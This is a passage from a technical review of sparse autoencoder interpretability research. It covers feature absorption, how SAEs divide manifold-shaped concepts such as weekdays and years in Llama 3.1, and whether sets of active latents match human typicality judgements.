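Matryoshka SAEs discourage absorption through the loss, which requires their first few latents to reconstruct every activation without the later ones. If "bird" is one of these early latents and "penguin" is a later one, the early latents reconstruct penguin activations poorly when "bird" doesn't fire, so not firing no longer lowers the total loss.

Bussmann and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 2B, using a Matryoshka SAE with 65,536 latents in five nested groups, the smallest with 2,048. With 40 active latents per token, its absorption rate was 5 per cent, compared with 49 per cent for BatchTopK. It also needed an average of one latent per letter, where BatchTopK needed three. However, it explained 70 per cent of the variance in the activations instead of 72, and took about 50 per cent longer to train.

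Hedging is a less visible drawback. The inner groups are in effect narrow SAEs, so they hedge more. Chanin and colleagues noticed that absorption subtracts part of the specific feature from a general latent's encoder, while hedging adds some of it. To balance the two errors, they gave the inner groups less weight in the loss, multiplying it by 0.75 at each step inwards. This beat both standard and ordinary Matryoshka SAEs on several tests, and absorption stayed low. But they also show that a single weight can't always balance the errors for every feature, because features differ in how often they occur together.

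*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) introduces an SAE with the hierarchy built in. Each general latent has a small SAE attached to it, whose sublatents can be active only when the general latent is. A corgi is then represented as "dog" plus whatever distinguishes a corgi from other dogs, and "dog" stays active whenever the "corgi" sublatent is. On the first-letter test, this design had less absorption than a standard TopK SAE, and absorption rose more slowly with width. It also reconstructed activations better, with little extra computation.

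In another test, they translated 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German and compared the eight most active latents at the last token of each version. On average, English and French versions shared 3.8 of the eight, up from 3.1 with the standard SAE, and French and Spanish versions shared 5.1, up from 4.4. The overlap rose for every pair of languages, so passages with the same meaning had more similar codes.

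This kind of hierarchy restores similarity between members of a category, but not degrees of similarity, because only one sublatent can be active under each general latent. If a corgi, a greyhound and a shih tzu each activate "dog" at 1 and their own sublatent at 1, every pair of codes has a cosine similarity of 0.5. With 16 sublatents per general latent, the sublatents' directions lie in a space of only four dimensions, so they cannot all be orthogonal. If the network represents some breeds as more similar than others, the angles between these directions may again encode that information.

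*C²R* (2026), a newer method, adds a term to the training loss to make the directions of different latents less similar. It reports less absorption than BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs without worse reconstruction, including on a model with about 8 billion parameters. It also reports the lowest score for "feature composition", the average cosine between each latent and its nearest neighbour in the dictionary. Bussmann and colleagues use the same score, and both papers treat a low value as an improvement. That is reasonable for the penguin latent, whose high cosine with "bird" would drop once both latents were active. But a dictionary with one latent for each day of the week would score badly because Monday and Tuesday have a cosine of 0.62, which reflects how the network arranges the days.

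## Years, temperatures and colours in Llama 3.1

An SAE can reconstruct the circle of weekdays with one latent per day or with a few latents that several days share. In their April 2026 paper, Bhalla and colleagues asked which solution trained SAEs learn for weekdays and other ordered concepts. They studied nine concepts in Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available language model from Meta, using five types of SAE.

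### Sums of points on shapes

In the linear picture, an activation is a sum of arrows f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …, and each arrow can change its length but not its direction. Bhalla and colleagues let every term be a point on a manifold instead:

x = m₁ + m₂ + m₃ + …

In a sentence about a freezing Wednesday, m₁ could be Wednesday's position on the weekday circle and m₂ a position near the cold end of a temperature line. Most manifolds contribute nothing to a given activation. The paper calls this model an additive mixture of manifolds. A feature with one direction and a varying strength is the special case where the manifold is a straight line.

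Standard methods for finding manifolds assume that each data point lies on just one of them, so they sort the data points into groups. This doesn't work for a mixture like the activation for the freezing Wednesday, which is the sum of a point on the circle and a point on the line, and so lies on neither. Bhalla and colleagues therefore sort the latents into groups instead.

To see one manifold at a time, they wrote prompts that vary in a single respect, such as the temperature outside in degrees Fahrenheit. They recorded the activation of each prompt's last token at layer 19.

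| Concept | Number of prompts | Shape of the activations |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 150 | Line |
| Age in years | 99 | Line |
| Day of the week, with a time of day | 420 | Circle |
| Year | 199 | Helix |
| Colour, given as a hex code | About 900 | Paraboloid (a bowl) |
| Place, given by coordinates | About 4,000 | Branching tree |

The other three concepts, formality, sentence length and political bias, each varied along one dimension.

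Plots of activations don't show that the model uses these shapes, so the researchers also moved activations along them. For the weekdays, they averaged the activations within each section of the circle and marked evenly spaced points on the straight lines between neighbouring averages. They shifted the activation of one base prompt towards each point in turn, asked the model what day it was, and recorded the probability of each day's name. For temperature, they recorded the probabilities of words such as "freezing", "chilly" and "hot". The intermediate points test whether a gradual change in position changes the output gradually, which swapping one day for another cannot test. The experiment involves no SAE latents, so it is evidence about the network's geometry, not the SAE's.

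### Capture, shattering and dilution

A group of latents captures a manifold if the group is small and fixed, and its contribution to the reconstruction closely matches each point on the manifold. "Small" means that the group has about as many latents as there are dimensions in the smallest flat space containing the manifold, which is two for a circle and three for a helix.

If an SAE uses many more latents than that, it tiles the manifold. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two kinds of tiling. In shattering, each latent covers its own region, and only one or a few are active at any point. In dilution, more latents are active at each point, and the active set changes gradually along the manifold. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a blog post on the same work by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes shattering as a unique latent for every point. No finite dictionary could do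 that for a continuous circle, so the definition by regions is better.

The formal definitions use a score called signed cohesion. For every pair of latents in a group, the researchers estimate whether one being active makes the other more or less likely to be active, taking all other latents into account. Cohesion is the number of pairs that attract minus the number that exclude each other, divided by the number of pairs. Three possible codes for the weekdays illustrate the definitions:

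| Regime | Size of the group | Cohesion | Weekday example | Active-set overlap for days one, two and three apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | About the number of dimensions | Near 1 | Two latents, both active on every day | 1, 1, 1 |
| Shattering | Much larger | Near −1 | One latent per day | 0, 0, 0 |
| Dilution | Much larger | In between | Seven latents, each active on three neighbouring days | 0.50, 0.20, 0 |

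In the capture example, one latent points right and the other points up. The circle is far enough from the origin that both latents stay above zero at every point on it.

Each code represents the similarity between days differently. Under capture, all days activate the same latents, so only the latents' values reflect the order of the week. Under shattering, only the angles between decoder directions reflect it. In the diluted code, the sets of active latents follow the order of the week.

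Bhalla and colleagues consider dilution the most troublesome regime for interpretability, because it spreads a shape over many redundant latents with no clear organisation. But a regular form of dilution is the best of the three regimes for reading graded similarity from the active sets. Whether real dilution is regular enough has to be determined from the experiments.

### When capture is guaranteed

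The paper proves a theorem about capture. Suppose a manifold lies in a flat space of k dimensions, and the dictionary contains k latents whose directions span that space. Let μ be the largest cosine, ignoring its sign, between any two directions in the whole dictionary. If

μ < 1/(2k − 1)

and the SAE reconstructs every point on the manifold with an error of at most ε, then those k latents alone reconstruct it with an error proportional to ε. The limit on μ is 1/3 for a circle (k = 2) and 1/5 for a helix (k = 3).

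The bound on the error contains the factor 1/(1 − (2k − 1)μ), which grows without limit as μ approaches the threshold. For a circle, this factor is 1.4 if μ is 0.1 and 10 if μ is 0.3.

A code can represent similarity through the angles between its latents, but the limit allows only weak similarity to be stored this way. In the idealised week with one latent per day, neighbouring days have a cosine of 0.62 and days three apart have a cosine of −0.90. Both exceed 1/3 in magnitude, so the guarantee does not cover this dictionary. A dictionary that meets the condition has to express strong similarity through shared latents and their values.

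If the limit is broken, the theorem no longer guarantees capture, but capture may still occur. The theorem also assumes that the k spanning latents exist, so it doesn't establish whether training will produce them. Its proof relies on codes from orthogonal matching pursuit, which repeatedly picks the best-fitting direction and refits the values for all the directions chosen so far. An SAE's encoder computes all its values in one step and may choose worse ones.

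The proof allows negative coefficients, but an SAE's latent values are never negative. Two latents can therefore reach only the wedge between their directions, which cannot contain a full circle centred on the bias. Three latents with directions in the plane can cover such a circle, but at least one pair of those directions will have a cosine with an absolute value of 0.5 or more, which is above the limit. So the guarantee can hold for a full circle only if the circle is off-centre, as in the capture example. The guarantee does not apply to the code with "right", "up", "left" and "down" latents, which represents the week compactly.

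The condition is hard to meet even though the space has enough room for the directions. One of the dictionaries for Llama has 32,768 directions in 4,096 dimensions, and if these were random, the largest cosine between any two would be about 0.1. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) found that the cosines between decoder directions in standard SAEs for vision models cluster sharply around zero. However, the condition concerns the largest cosine in the dictionary, so a single close pair is enough to break it.

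### Overlap between latents that are never active together

A worst-case limit treats all pairs of latents alike, including pairs that are never active on the same input. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, propose a measure that takes use into account. The effective interference between latents i and j is

Iᵢⱼ = (dᵢ · dⱼ) × average of zᵢzⱼ over all inputs

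If two latents are never active together, the average is zero, so their interference is zero whatever the angle between them. By this measure, the Monday and Tuesday latents do not interfere.

This makes the conflict look less serious, because the overlap that carries similarity between days doesn't have to disturb the code for any single day, but it doesn't change the theorem. Costa and Tolooshams call the largest cosine a worst-case bound that ignores which latents occur together, but they don't prove that capture follows from a weaker condition.

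The angle is also still useful for comparing inputs when interference is zero. Effective interference multiplies two values from the same code, while the angle term in the similarity of two reconstructions multiplies a value from one code by a value from another. Monday and Tuesday therefore still have a similarity of 0.62.

Costa and Tolooshams trained four types of SAE on Pythia-160M, a small open language model. In a restricted version, whose encoder and decoder shared the same directions and had no bias, pairs of latents that were often active together ended up nearly at right angles. When the encoder could learn its own directions, as in ordinary SAEs, many such pairs kept a positive cosine. The absolute values of the interactions between different latents then added up to roughly 40 to 50 per cent of the average squared length of the reconstructions. Ordinary SAEs thus keep considerable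 overlap even between latents that are active together, and an analysis that treats the dictionary as orthogonal would miss it.

### Forty-eight artificial shapes

Bhalla and colleagues first tested their three regimes on data whose true composition they knew. They took eight kinds of shape, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips, and made six variants of each. They scaled all 48 to the same average size and placed them at random in a 128-dimensional space. Each test activation was the sum of one point from each of four randomly chosen shapes, plus a tiny amount of noise. The SAEs were TopK models with 512 latents, and K ranged from 3 to 25.

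To measure capture, the researchers chose the n decoder directions that best accounted for a shape. They set all other latents to zero and compared the resulting partial reconstruction with the shape's true contribution:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the partial reconstruction) / (variance of the true contribution)

A value near 1 when n equals the number of dimensions means that a compact group has captured the shape.

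Capture worked best at an intermediate number of active latents (K), and estimates of which latents attract or exclude one another separated the shapes most cleanly when K was around 8 to 16. This may be because a sum of four shapes, which average about 2.6 dimensions each, needs about 10.5 values. With K = 3, there are fewer active latents than shapes, so some latents have to represent combinations of shapes, much as a "red triangle" latent does. With K = 25, the SAE has more active latents than it needs and covers the same regions several times over.

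Goodfire places dilution "conceptually" between shattering and capture because dilution's latents are partly shared. However, capture occurred at middle values of K and dilution at high values. Allowing more active latents therefore does not lead steadily towards capture, which matters when choosing an SAE.

The experiment shows that an SAE can capture several superposed shapes under very favourable conditions. Every activation contained the same number of shapes, so a single K could suit every input. The 48 shapes also need only 126 dimensions in total, so they could all have fit in the space at right angles to one another, but they were placed at random and overlapped somewhat.

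The procedure for choosing latents can also miss a latent that points opposite to one already chosen. After picking a latent, it removes everything along that latent's direction before looking for the next. For example, a dictionary with the latents "right", "up", "left" and "down" can reconstruct a centred circle perfectly. But once the procedure has picked "right", no horizontal variation remains to explain, so it never picks "left", although the code needs "left" for half the circle. The resulting group of "right" and "up" gets an R² of only 0.5. A low score may therefore mean that the test missed an opposed latent rather than that the SAE broke up the shape.

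### What trained SAEs did in Llama

For the test on Llama, the researchers trained L1, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs, each with 32,768 or 65,536 latents, on 500 million tokens of the Pile, a large public collection of text. The main analysis included only SAEs that explained more than 85 per cent of the variance in the activations, and 16 of the 25 listed did.

The partial reconstructions improved as the researchers added latents, but levelled off only when the group contained many more latents than there were dimensions. The researchers conclude that the SAEs dilute the shapes. This result is an average over concepts and SAE types, so some combinations could do much better. It also relies on the same selection procedure, whose limitation could make the groups look less compact than they are. How much this matters depends on whether the real shapes lie off-centre.

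Plots of individual latents give more direct evidence. For every SAE, the researchers plotted how strongly the ten most relevant latents responded to each year. The responses rose and fell smoothly, and each latent covered a limited range of years that overlapped with its neighbours' ranges. The paper compares these curves to those of neurons in the brain that each respond to a range of positions or angles and together encode the value.

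Most of the SAEs had learned some latents for the decade and others for the last digit, which became active once every ten years. A code of this kind contains two sorts of likeness. Suppose each year activates exactly one decade latent and one digit latent:

| Pair of years | Shared latent | Active-set overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 and 1987 | Decade | 0.33 |
| 1987 and 1997 | Last digit | 0.33 |
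| 1980 and 1989 | Decade | 0.33 |
| 1989 and 1990 | None | 0 |

In this code, 1987 is equally close to 1985 and 1997, and 1989 is closer to 1980 than to 1990. The overlapping ranges in the real SAEs should make the break between decades less sharp, but a similarity score would still depend on shared digits as well as closeness in time.

The mixture is a fault if the latents are supposed to match the calendar, but it may accurately reflect how the network represents years, because a helix that turned once per decade would itself place 1987 near 1997. Another possible cause is that Llama 3.1 splits numbers into chunks of up to three digits, so the last token of "1987" is just "7". Some of the digit latents may only identify the current token.

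For temperature, Goodfire shows a latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" that is active at one end of the line and another for extreme heat that is active at the other. Each label describes its own end well, but a reader couldn't tell from either label alone that the model has a single scale from cold to hot, or where a mild day belongs on it.

The researchers also compared different SAEs. Their decoder directions and their latents' activity on ordinary text matched only weakly, but their patterns of latent activity matched well on inputs from a single manifold. SAEs can therefore divide a manifold among different latents and still encode similar positions for the inputs on it.

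### Why SAE types divide a shape differently

Bhalla and colleagues coloured the space around the weekdays according to the most active latent. Each day got its own region, but the regions' outlines depended on the type of SAE. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains such differences by a latent's receptive field, the part of activation space where the latent is above zero.

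With ReLU or JumpReLU, a latent is active when a weighted sum of the activation's entries exceeds a threshold, so its receptive field is everything on one side of a flat boundary. The latent can be specific to a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all others.

In a TopK SAE, a latent's pre-activation also has to be among the K largest for the latent to be active. This rule divides the space into wedges that start from a common point, so TopK suits concepts that differ in direction. Because K is the same for every input, TopK also suits concepts that all need the same number of dimensions.

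Hindupur and colleagues tested this on artificial clusters in a plane, each standing for a concept. A straight line could separate each cluster far from the origin from the others, but not the clusters near the origin. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached an F1 score of 1 for a distant cluster but never exceeded 0.5 for one near the origin. TopK did moderately on both.

A second experiment used five clusters with between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK SAEs used the same number of latents for each cluster and explained 80 per cent of its variance only when K was larger than its dimension. The ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs used more latents for clusters with more dimensions.

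The effect of these receptive fields on graded similarity depends on the shape. On a straight temperature line, a ReLU latent can only be active above or below some temperature, because its field includes everything beyond the boundary. Several such latents with different thresholds give nested active sets, like the ones Tversky proposed for loudness, so similar temperatures share more latents. The cold and hot latents that Goodfire describes fit this pattern, but two examples are weak evidence. A TopK latent can also specialise in mild weather, if it ranks among the k most active latents only in the middle of the line.

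Hindupur and colleagues cite the weekday circle as a concept that flat boundaries cannot separate. This seems too strong for a circle of fixed radius, since a straight line can separate any one day from the other six. Separation becomes difficult when the strength of the concept varies, because a strongly represented Tuesday can then cross the threshold of the Monday latent. A TopK wedge depends mainly on the angle, so it handles this variation better.

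Hindupur and colleagues designed an SAE called SpaDE to handle both kinds of difficulty. Each of its latents corresponds to a point in activation space, and the latent's value depends on how close the activation is to that point. The values always add up to 1, but the number of active latents can vary. SpaDE had the most specific latents in their experiments with artificial clusters, a small language model trained on an artificial grammar, and images.

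The SpaDE paper treats it as a success that SpaDE's codes for different concepts had almost no similarity, whereas ReLU codes for different clusters often looked alike. Low similarity is a sensible goal for unrelated concepts, and the paper studies only concepts that exclude one another. But weekdays also exclude one another, and if the codes for Monday and Tuesday have nothing in common, they don't represent how close the two days are.

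Bhalla and colleagues raise a different objection, that landmarks cannot separate a sum into its parts. If an activation is the sum of a day and a colour, the nearest landmark represents a combination such as "Monday and red". Seven days and seven colours would need up to 49 landmarks, and none of them would lie on the weekday circle. The SpaDE model they trained on Llama explained about 62 per cent of the variance, well below their threshold of 85 per cent.

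### Grouping latents by when they are active

If an SAE spreads a shape over many latents, someone who doesn't know the shape in advance has to find out which latents belong together. Engels and colleagues grouped latents by decoder direction. Bhalla and colleagues argue that this has no sound basis, because latents that capture a circle may have directions at right angles, like "right" and "up", and latents that tile neighbouring regions need not have similar directions. They looked at the latents' patterns of activity instead.

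Their tool is the Ising model, which physicists devised for magnets made of many small parts that each point up or down. Here every latent has a state s, which is 1 if it is active and −1 if it is not. The model gives each combination of states a probability

p(s) ∝ exp(sum of Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ over all pairs + sum of hᵢsᵢ over all latents)

The number hᵢ reflects how often latent i is active in general. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if two latents tend to be in the same state and negative if they tend to exclude each other. With only two latents, there is a simple formula:

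J = ¼ ln[(both active × neither active) / (only i active × only j active)]

Suppose each latent is active on 100 of 1,000 tokens:

| Tokens on which both are active | Coupling J |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.71 |
| 10, as expected by chance | 0 |
| 1 | −0.63 |

With more latents, each coupling describes the association between two latents that remains after the model has accounted for the others. For instance, latents for snow and for presents may often occur together only because both occur with a latent for Christmas. Their correlation is then positive, but their coupling is close to zero.

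After estimating the couplings, the researchers look for groups of latents with strong positive or negative couplings. Negative couplings are as informative as positive ones because latents that each cover a different part of a shape are seldom active together. Finally, the researchers check whether each group's codes vary mainly along a few dimensions, as the codes should if the group represents a manifold.

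To compare this method with others, the researchers took the three most relevant latents for each of three concepts (colours, weekdays and temperature) and tested whether five measures of similarity between latents could separate the concepts. The Ising couplings and the conditional probability of being active together separated them most clearly. Decoder cosine similarity and the correlation between latent values failed to separate them.

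The test is small, with nine latents making 36 pairs, only nine of which are within the same concept. Conditional co-activation, which requires no model fitting, did about as well as the Ising couplings, so the comparison gives little reason to prefer the more elaborate method. In theory, the Ising model is better because it separates direct from indirect links, but nine latents are too few to show the benefit.

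Angles between latents can still carry information about meaning, even though decoder cosine failed on these latents. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) compared the cosine between latents with the similarity of their written explanations and found a moderate rank correlation of 0.42. That test measured general similarity in meaning, whereas Bhalla and colleagues tested membership of a particular shape. Angles had also been enough to find the weekday circle in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. Differences between the models, the SAEs or the tests could each explain the different results.

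The researchers then applied their method to a whole BatchTopK dictionary with an average of 64 active latents per token. The method found separate groups for temperature, colours and political bias without being given these concepts in advance. It also found a group the researchers had not been looking for, which reflects how uncertain or imprecise a measurement is in scientific text. The paper's examples of groups found this way do not include the weekdays.

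Bhalla and colleagues compared several ways to plot the shape represented by a known group of latents, using weekdays and colours. Projecting the activations onto the space spanned by the group's decoder directions was more faithful to the original shape than using the latent values as coordinates. So the directions remain important even when they are a poor guide to which latents belong together. But the points in the more faithful plot come from the network's own activations, and the SAE is used only to select the space. The plot therefore shows that the SAE has found the right part of activation space, which is a weaker result than showing that the latent values preserve the distances.

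Grouping works least well for dilution, which is what the researchers found in Llama. According to the paper's analysis, capture and shattering produce well-defined groups because all pairs within a group behave alike, but dilution does not because it mixes attraction and exclusion. The researchers describe grouping after training as a workaround until there are SAEs that treat shapes as basic units, and Goodfire says it is developing such designs.

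### Whether manifolds explain other failures of SAEs

Bhalla and colleagues also suggest that manifolds could partly explain several problems with SAEs, including feature splitting, feature absorption, and disappointing results when researchers use latents to classify inputs or steer a model. This is plausible for splitting, because if a larger dictionary divides a continuous scale more finely, a researcher who reads the labels one by one will see only a longer list of narrow concepts.

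It remains a hypothesis, because the experiments measure how SAEs divide shapes, not whether these problems are rarer for concepts that don't form shapes. There is evidence that absorption doesn't require manifolds, since Chanin and colleagues produced it in artificial data with only a few separate features.

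## Human typicality compared with sets of active latents

Unlike weekdays or years, birds and pieces of furniture have no agreed order, so the standard for them has to come from people's judgements. Researchers have compared typicality ratings from the 1970s with language model activations and with SAE codes.

### Typicality in language models

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, digitised three classic data sets that record how typical of its category people consider each item. An orange, for instance, is a typical fruit, and a squash is a less typical one. Eleanor Rosch published two of the sets, in 1973 and 1975, and Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg published the third in 1978. The three sets cover 1,049 items in 34 categories.

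The researchers tested more than 40 models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each item, they took the vector for its static embedding, which a model looks up before it processes any context, and its activation vectors at every later layer in a prompt such as "This is a robin." If a word had several tokens, they averaged the vectors.

Their first question was whether the vectors fall into the same categories that people use. They sorted the vectors into as many clusters as there were human categories and scored the result by adjusted mutual information (AMI). Bolik and colleagues, who later repeated the test with SAEs, define it as

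AMI = (I(U; V) − E) / (max(H(U), H(V)) − E)

Here U is the division into human categories and V is the division into clusters. I(U; V) is their mutual information, or how much knowing an item's cluster reduces uncertainty about its category. H is the entropy of a division, and I(U; V) cannot exceed the entropy of either one. E is the average mutual information for random clusters of the same sizes. AMI is 1 for identical divisions and about 0 for chance agreement.

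Suppose there are three birds and three fruits, and the clustering puts the squash with the birds. The mutual information is 0.46 bits, random clusters of four and two items average 0.18 bits, and the larger of the two entropies is 1 bit. With so few items, this single mistake lowers AMI a lot, to (0.46 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) = 0.34.

At each model's best layer, AMI averaged about 0.55. BERT-large, an older model with only 340 million parameters, reached 0.60. For static embeddings, the paper's main text gives an average of about 0.45, but most values in its detailed results are below 0.1. Bolik and colleagues found 0.06 to 0.12 for the static embeddings of eight models, which fits the lower figures.

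The second question was whether the models rank the members of a category as people do. Shani and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between each item and the name of its category, such as "robin" and "bird", and compared the result with the human ratings by Spearman correlation. This measure uses only ranks. If no items tie, it is

ρ = 1 − 6(D₁² + D₂² + …) / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of items and each D is the difference between an item's two ranks. Suppose people rank five birds in the order robin, sparrow, hawk, ostrich, penguin, and a model ranks them hawk, ostrich, robin, sparrow, penguin. Four birds are two places off, so the squared differences add up to 16 and ρ is 0.2.

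Most of the models' correlations were below that. The table gives some of the correlations for Rosch's 1975 data, which has 552 items. CLIP is trained to match images with captions, and the test used only the part that processes text.

| Model | Static embedding | Layer with the highest AMI |
|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.35 | (has only one layer) |
| CLIP text encoder (ViT-B/32) | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| BERT-large | 0.28 | 0.15 |
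| Gemma 2 9B | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.16 | 0.02 |

A correlation of 0.2 means that one ranking accounts for 4 per cent of the variance in the other. The layers that separated categories best generally did worse on typicality than the static embeddings. Word2vec did better than any of the large models that generate text, although it learns only from which words occur near one another. So text contains some information about typicality that cosine similarity can detect, and the larger models either lose it or store it in a form that cosine similarity doesn't detect.

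The paper is inconsistent about how the researchers obtained these numbers. In the main text, the comparison is with the category's name, but in the captions to the detailed results it is with the centre of a cluster. According to the captions, a higher human score also means that an item is less typical. A positive correlation would then mean disagreement, unless the researchers reversed the scale, but the text presents positive values as agreement.

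Shani and colleagues conclude that language models compress concepts more aggressively than people do, at the expense of nuance. They base this on a score that combines the information an item's cluster provides about the item with the average squared distance between an item's embedding and the centre of its cluster. Lower scores are better, and clusters made from the models' embeddings scored lower than the human categories. But those clusters were made with k-means, which is designed to make those squared distances small. People drew up their categories without seeing the embeddings, so the human categories were very unlikely to score as well, and the comparison does little to explain why typicality is missing.

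### Overlap instead of cosine similarity

The sets of latents active in an SAE might reflect human typicality even where cosine similarity between activations does not. If the latents stand for properties such as "flies" and "has feathers", typical birds could share more of them with "bird" than a penguin does. Bolik and colleagues tested this on the same data.

Their main results come from Google's Gemma 3 270M and an SAE with about 16,000 latents. The SAE, from Google's Gemma Scope 2, combines JumpReLU thresholds with Matryoshka training and was designed to have 60 to 150 active latents per token. They also tested four larger Gemma 3 models, GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

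They used the prompt "This is a robin." again and kept only the tokens of the inserted word. A word's active set contains every latent active on at least one of those tokens. The similarity of two words is the overlap (Jaccard similarity) of their active sets.

The researchers used one minus the overlap as the distance for clustering. They replaced k-means with k-medoids because an average of several sets is not a set. K-medoids represents each cluster by one of its members and needs only the distances between items. The table shows each model's highest AMI across all layers. Each Gemma model had six SAEs, and the last column gives the range of their scores.

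| Model | Activations (cosine) | SAEs (overlap) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.47 | 0.38 to 0.46 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.49 | 0.39 to 0.47 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.44 | 0.37 to 0.47 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.44 | 0.36 to 0.46 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.27 to 0.44 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.31 | 0.29 |

The main SAE scored 0.42, compared with 0.47 for the activations. In the three largest Gemma models, the best SAE did slightly better than the activations, although picking the best of six gives the SAEs an advantage. Sets of active latents therefore preserve most of the division into categories for Gemma, and noticeably less for GPT-2 and Llama.

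For every Gemma model and both dictionary sizes, the SAE with the most active latents had the highest score. One reason may be that small sets allow only a few degrees of overlap. If two words each have 15 active latents, their overlap has 16 possible values, so many pairs will tie. With 100 active latents each, there are 101 possible values.

Within most categories, the correlation between human typicality and an item's overlap with its category's name fluctuated around zero, in every model and at every depth. The models' own cosine similarities correlated with typicality about as weakly. The category "crime" was an exception in the static embeddings, where its correlation was strongly negative in many models and strongly positive in Llama 3.1 8B.

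However, a plot of separate categories can't distinguish a weak positive correlation from zero. McCloskey and Glucksberg's data have 449 items in 18 categories, or about 25 per category. Correlations between unrelated rankings of 25 items have a standard deviation of about 0.20. If the true correlation were 0.1, as it is for many of the models that Shani and colleagues tested, the correlations for individual categories would still fall on both sides of zero. The result rules out a strong relation with human typicality, but it doesn't show that overlap is worse than cosine similarity.

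For every SAE, rankings by overlap in active latents had a strong positive correlation with rankings by the cosine similarity of the activations at the same layer, though the correlation was clearly below 1. Rankings from different layers of the same model were also often similar, especially for SAEs with many active latents.

### Problems with comparing an item to its category's name

Both studies measure an item's typicality by its similarity to the category name, such as "bird". This can make a penguin look more typical than a robin, as the earlier bird codes showed. Comparing each item with the other members of the category, as Tversky did, avoids the problem. Bolik and colleagues computed the overlaps between items for their clusters but did not use them to rank typicality.

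The number of tokens in a word also affects the overlap. Suppose "bird" activates 100 latents and shares 40 of them with each of two other words. If the first word is a single token with 100 active latents, its overlap with "bird" is 40/160, or 0.25. If the second has two tokens with 180 active latents between them, its overlap is 40/240, or 0.17. Shani and colleagues found that Gemma models split the items into 1.65 tokens on average, so this would affect many comparisons.

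Active sets also reflect a word's role in its sentence. In a preliminary study, Bolik and colleagues took 30,000 short passages from the Pile and grouped those whose tokens shared many latents. One group was about political conferences. Another contained the openings of disambiguation pages, which list the possible meanings of a name, and included both a baseball player called Víctor Santos and the tubercled frog. In that group, the names overlapped more than the phrase "may refer to", which appeared in every passage. If two words can share many latents because both are headings, "robin" and "penguin" will share some because both end the same short sentence. These shared latents raise every overlap and make differences in meaning harder to see.

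### From "shovel" to "yellow shovel"

To find out why overlap fails to match human intuition, Bolik and colleagues examined a simpler kind of similarity. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so if latents behave like a list of properties, the code for "yellow shovel" should contain every latent in the code for "shovel", plus some for yellow.

SAEs can behave this way. The researchers first trained some on artificial activations, which were sums of nearly orthogonal directions switched on or off at random. They compared the set of latents active for two features together with the union of the sets active for each feature alone. When the SAE was wide enough, the overlap was usually between 0.8 and 1.

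For real activations, they wrote 200 sequences by hand. Each began with a noun and added up to five adjectives, for properties such as colour, size and condition. They placed every phrase in the prompt "This is a …" and recorded the latents active on the noun's tokens only. The lost-latent rate after k adjectives is

R = (latents active for the bare noun but not after k adjectives) / (latents active for the bare noun)

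The loss relative to the bare noun was typically between 20 and 60 per cent in Gemma 3 270M. Across all the models, it rose with depth and levelled off at around 50 per cent in the later layers for a single adjective. Five adjectives raised it by roughly another 20 percentage points. Comparing each phrase with the previous one instead of the bare noun showed that the first adjective usually caused the largest loss.

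If the active set stays the same size, these rates imply low overlaps between "shovel" and "yellow shovel": 0.67 for a loss of 20 per cent, 0.33 for 50 per cent, and 0.25 for 60 per cent.

Part of the loss is unavoidable in a TopK SAE, because the number of active latents is fixed. If K is 32 and the adjective activates 8 new latents on a one-token noun, 8 old ones must drop out, a loss of 25 per cent. Only the GPT-2 SAEs are clearly TopK. Gemma's JumpReLU SAEs have no such limit and still lost latents at similar rates.

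### What became of the lost latents

The researchers checked whether lost latents had been active earlier in the network. They took the SAE from the layer where a latent was missing and applied it to the activations of all earlier layers. In Gemma 3 270M, the share of lost latents that had been active earlier was low in the early layers, rose to about 60 per cent in the middle layers and then fell again. The share was about 40 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B and about 80 per cent in Mistral 7B. In most Gemma models, these latents had usually been active on the noun itself and not only on other words in the phrase.

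Bolik and colleagues take this as a sign that the model still uses many of the lost latents, but the evidence is weak. In the earliest layers, the model has mixed little information from the adjective into the noun's activation, so the activation is nearly the same with or without the adjective. A latent that is active in those layers may still have been lost because of the adjective. The test also applies each SAE to layers it was not trained on.

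They then looked at pre-activations, the numbers that the encoder computes before it sets small or negative ones to zero. They counted a pre-activation as near zero if its size was no greater than the latent's learned threshold, or 0.1 for SAEs without thresholds, and as negative if it lay below that range. At the noun, about 80 per cent of the previously active lost latents in Gemma 3 270M were near zero and only a few were negative. Mistral 7B showed the opposite pattern, and GPT-2 fitted neither. The researchers suggest that Mistral removes such latents more strongly, but the differences are also what one would expect from the types of SAE:

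| Type of SAE | When a latent is inactive | Lost latents that had been active earlier |
|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU (Gemma) | Its pre-activation is below its threshold, and may still be positive. | Mostly near zero |
| ReLU (Mistral) | Its pre-activation is zero or less. | Almost all negative |
| TopK (GPT-2) | Its pre-activation is not among the K largest, and may be well above zero. | Few in either group |

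In a ReLU SAE, a lost latent can count as near zero only if its pre-activation falls in the narrow range between −0.1 and 0. In a TopK SAE, a latent can drop out despite a high pre-activation because other latents have higher ones. For Gemma, the near-zero group includes both latents just below their thresholds and latents with no response at all. The measure therefore can't distinguish a small change in degree, such as a slight weakening of an "is a tool" latent, from a complete loss of response.

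Some lost latents had never been active in an earlier layer. Most of these did not stay near zero or negative throughout, so no single pattern explains them.

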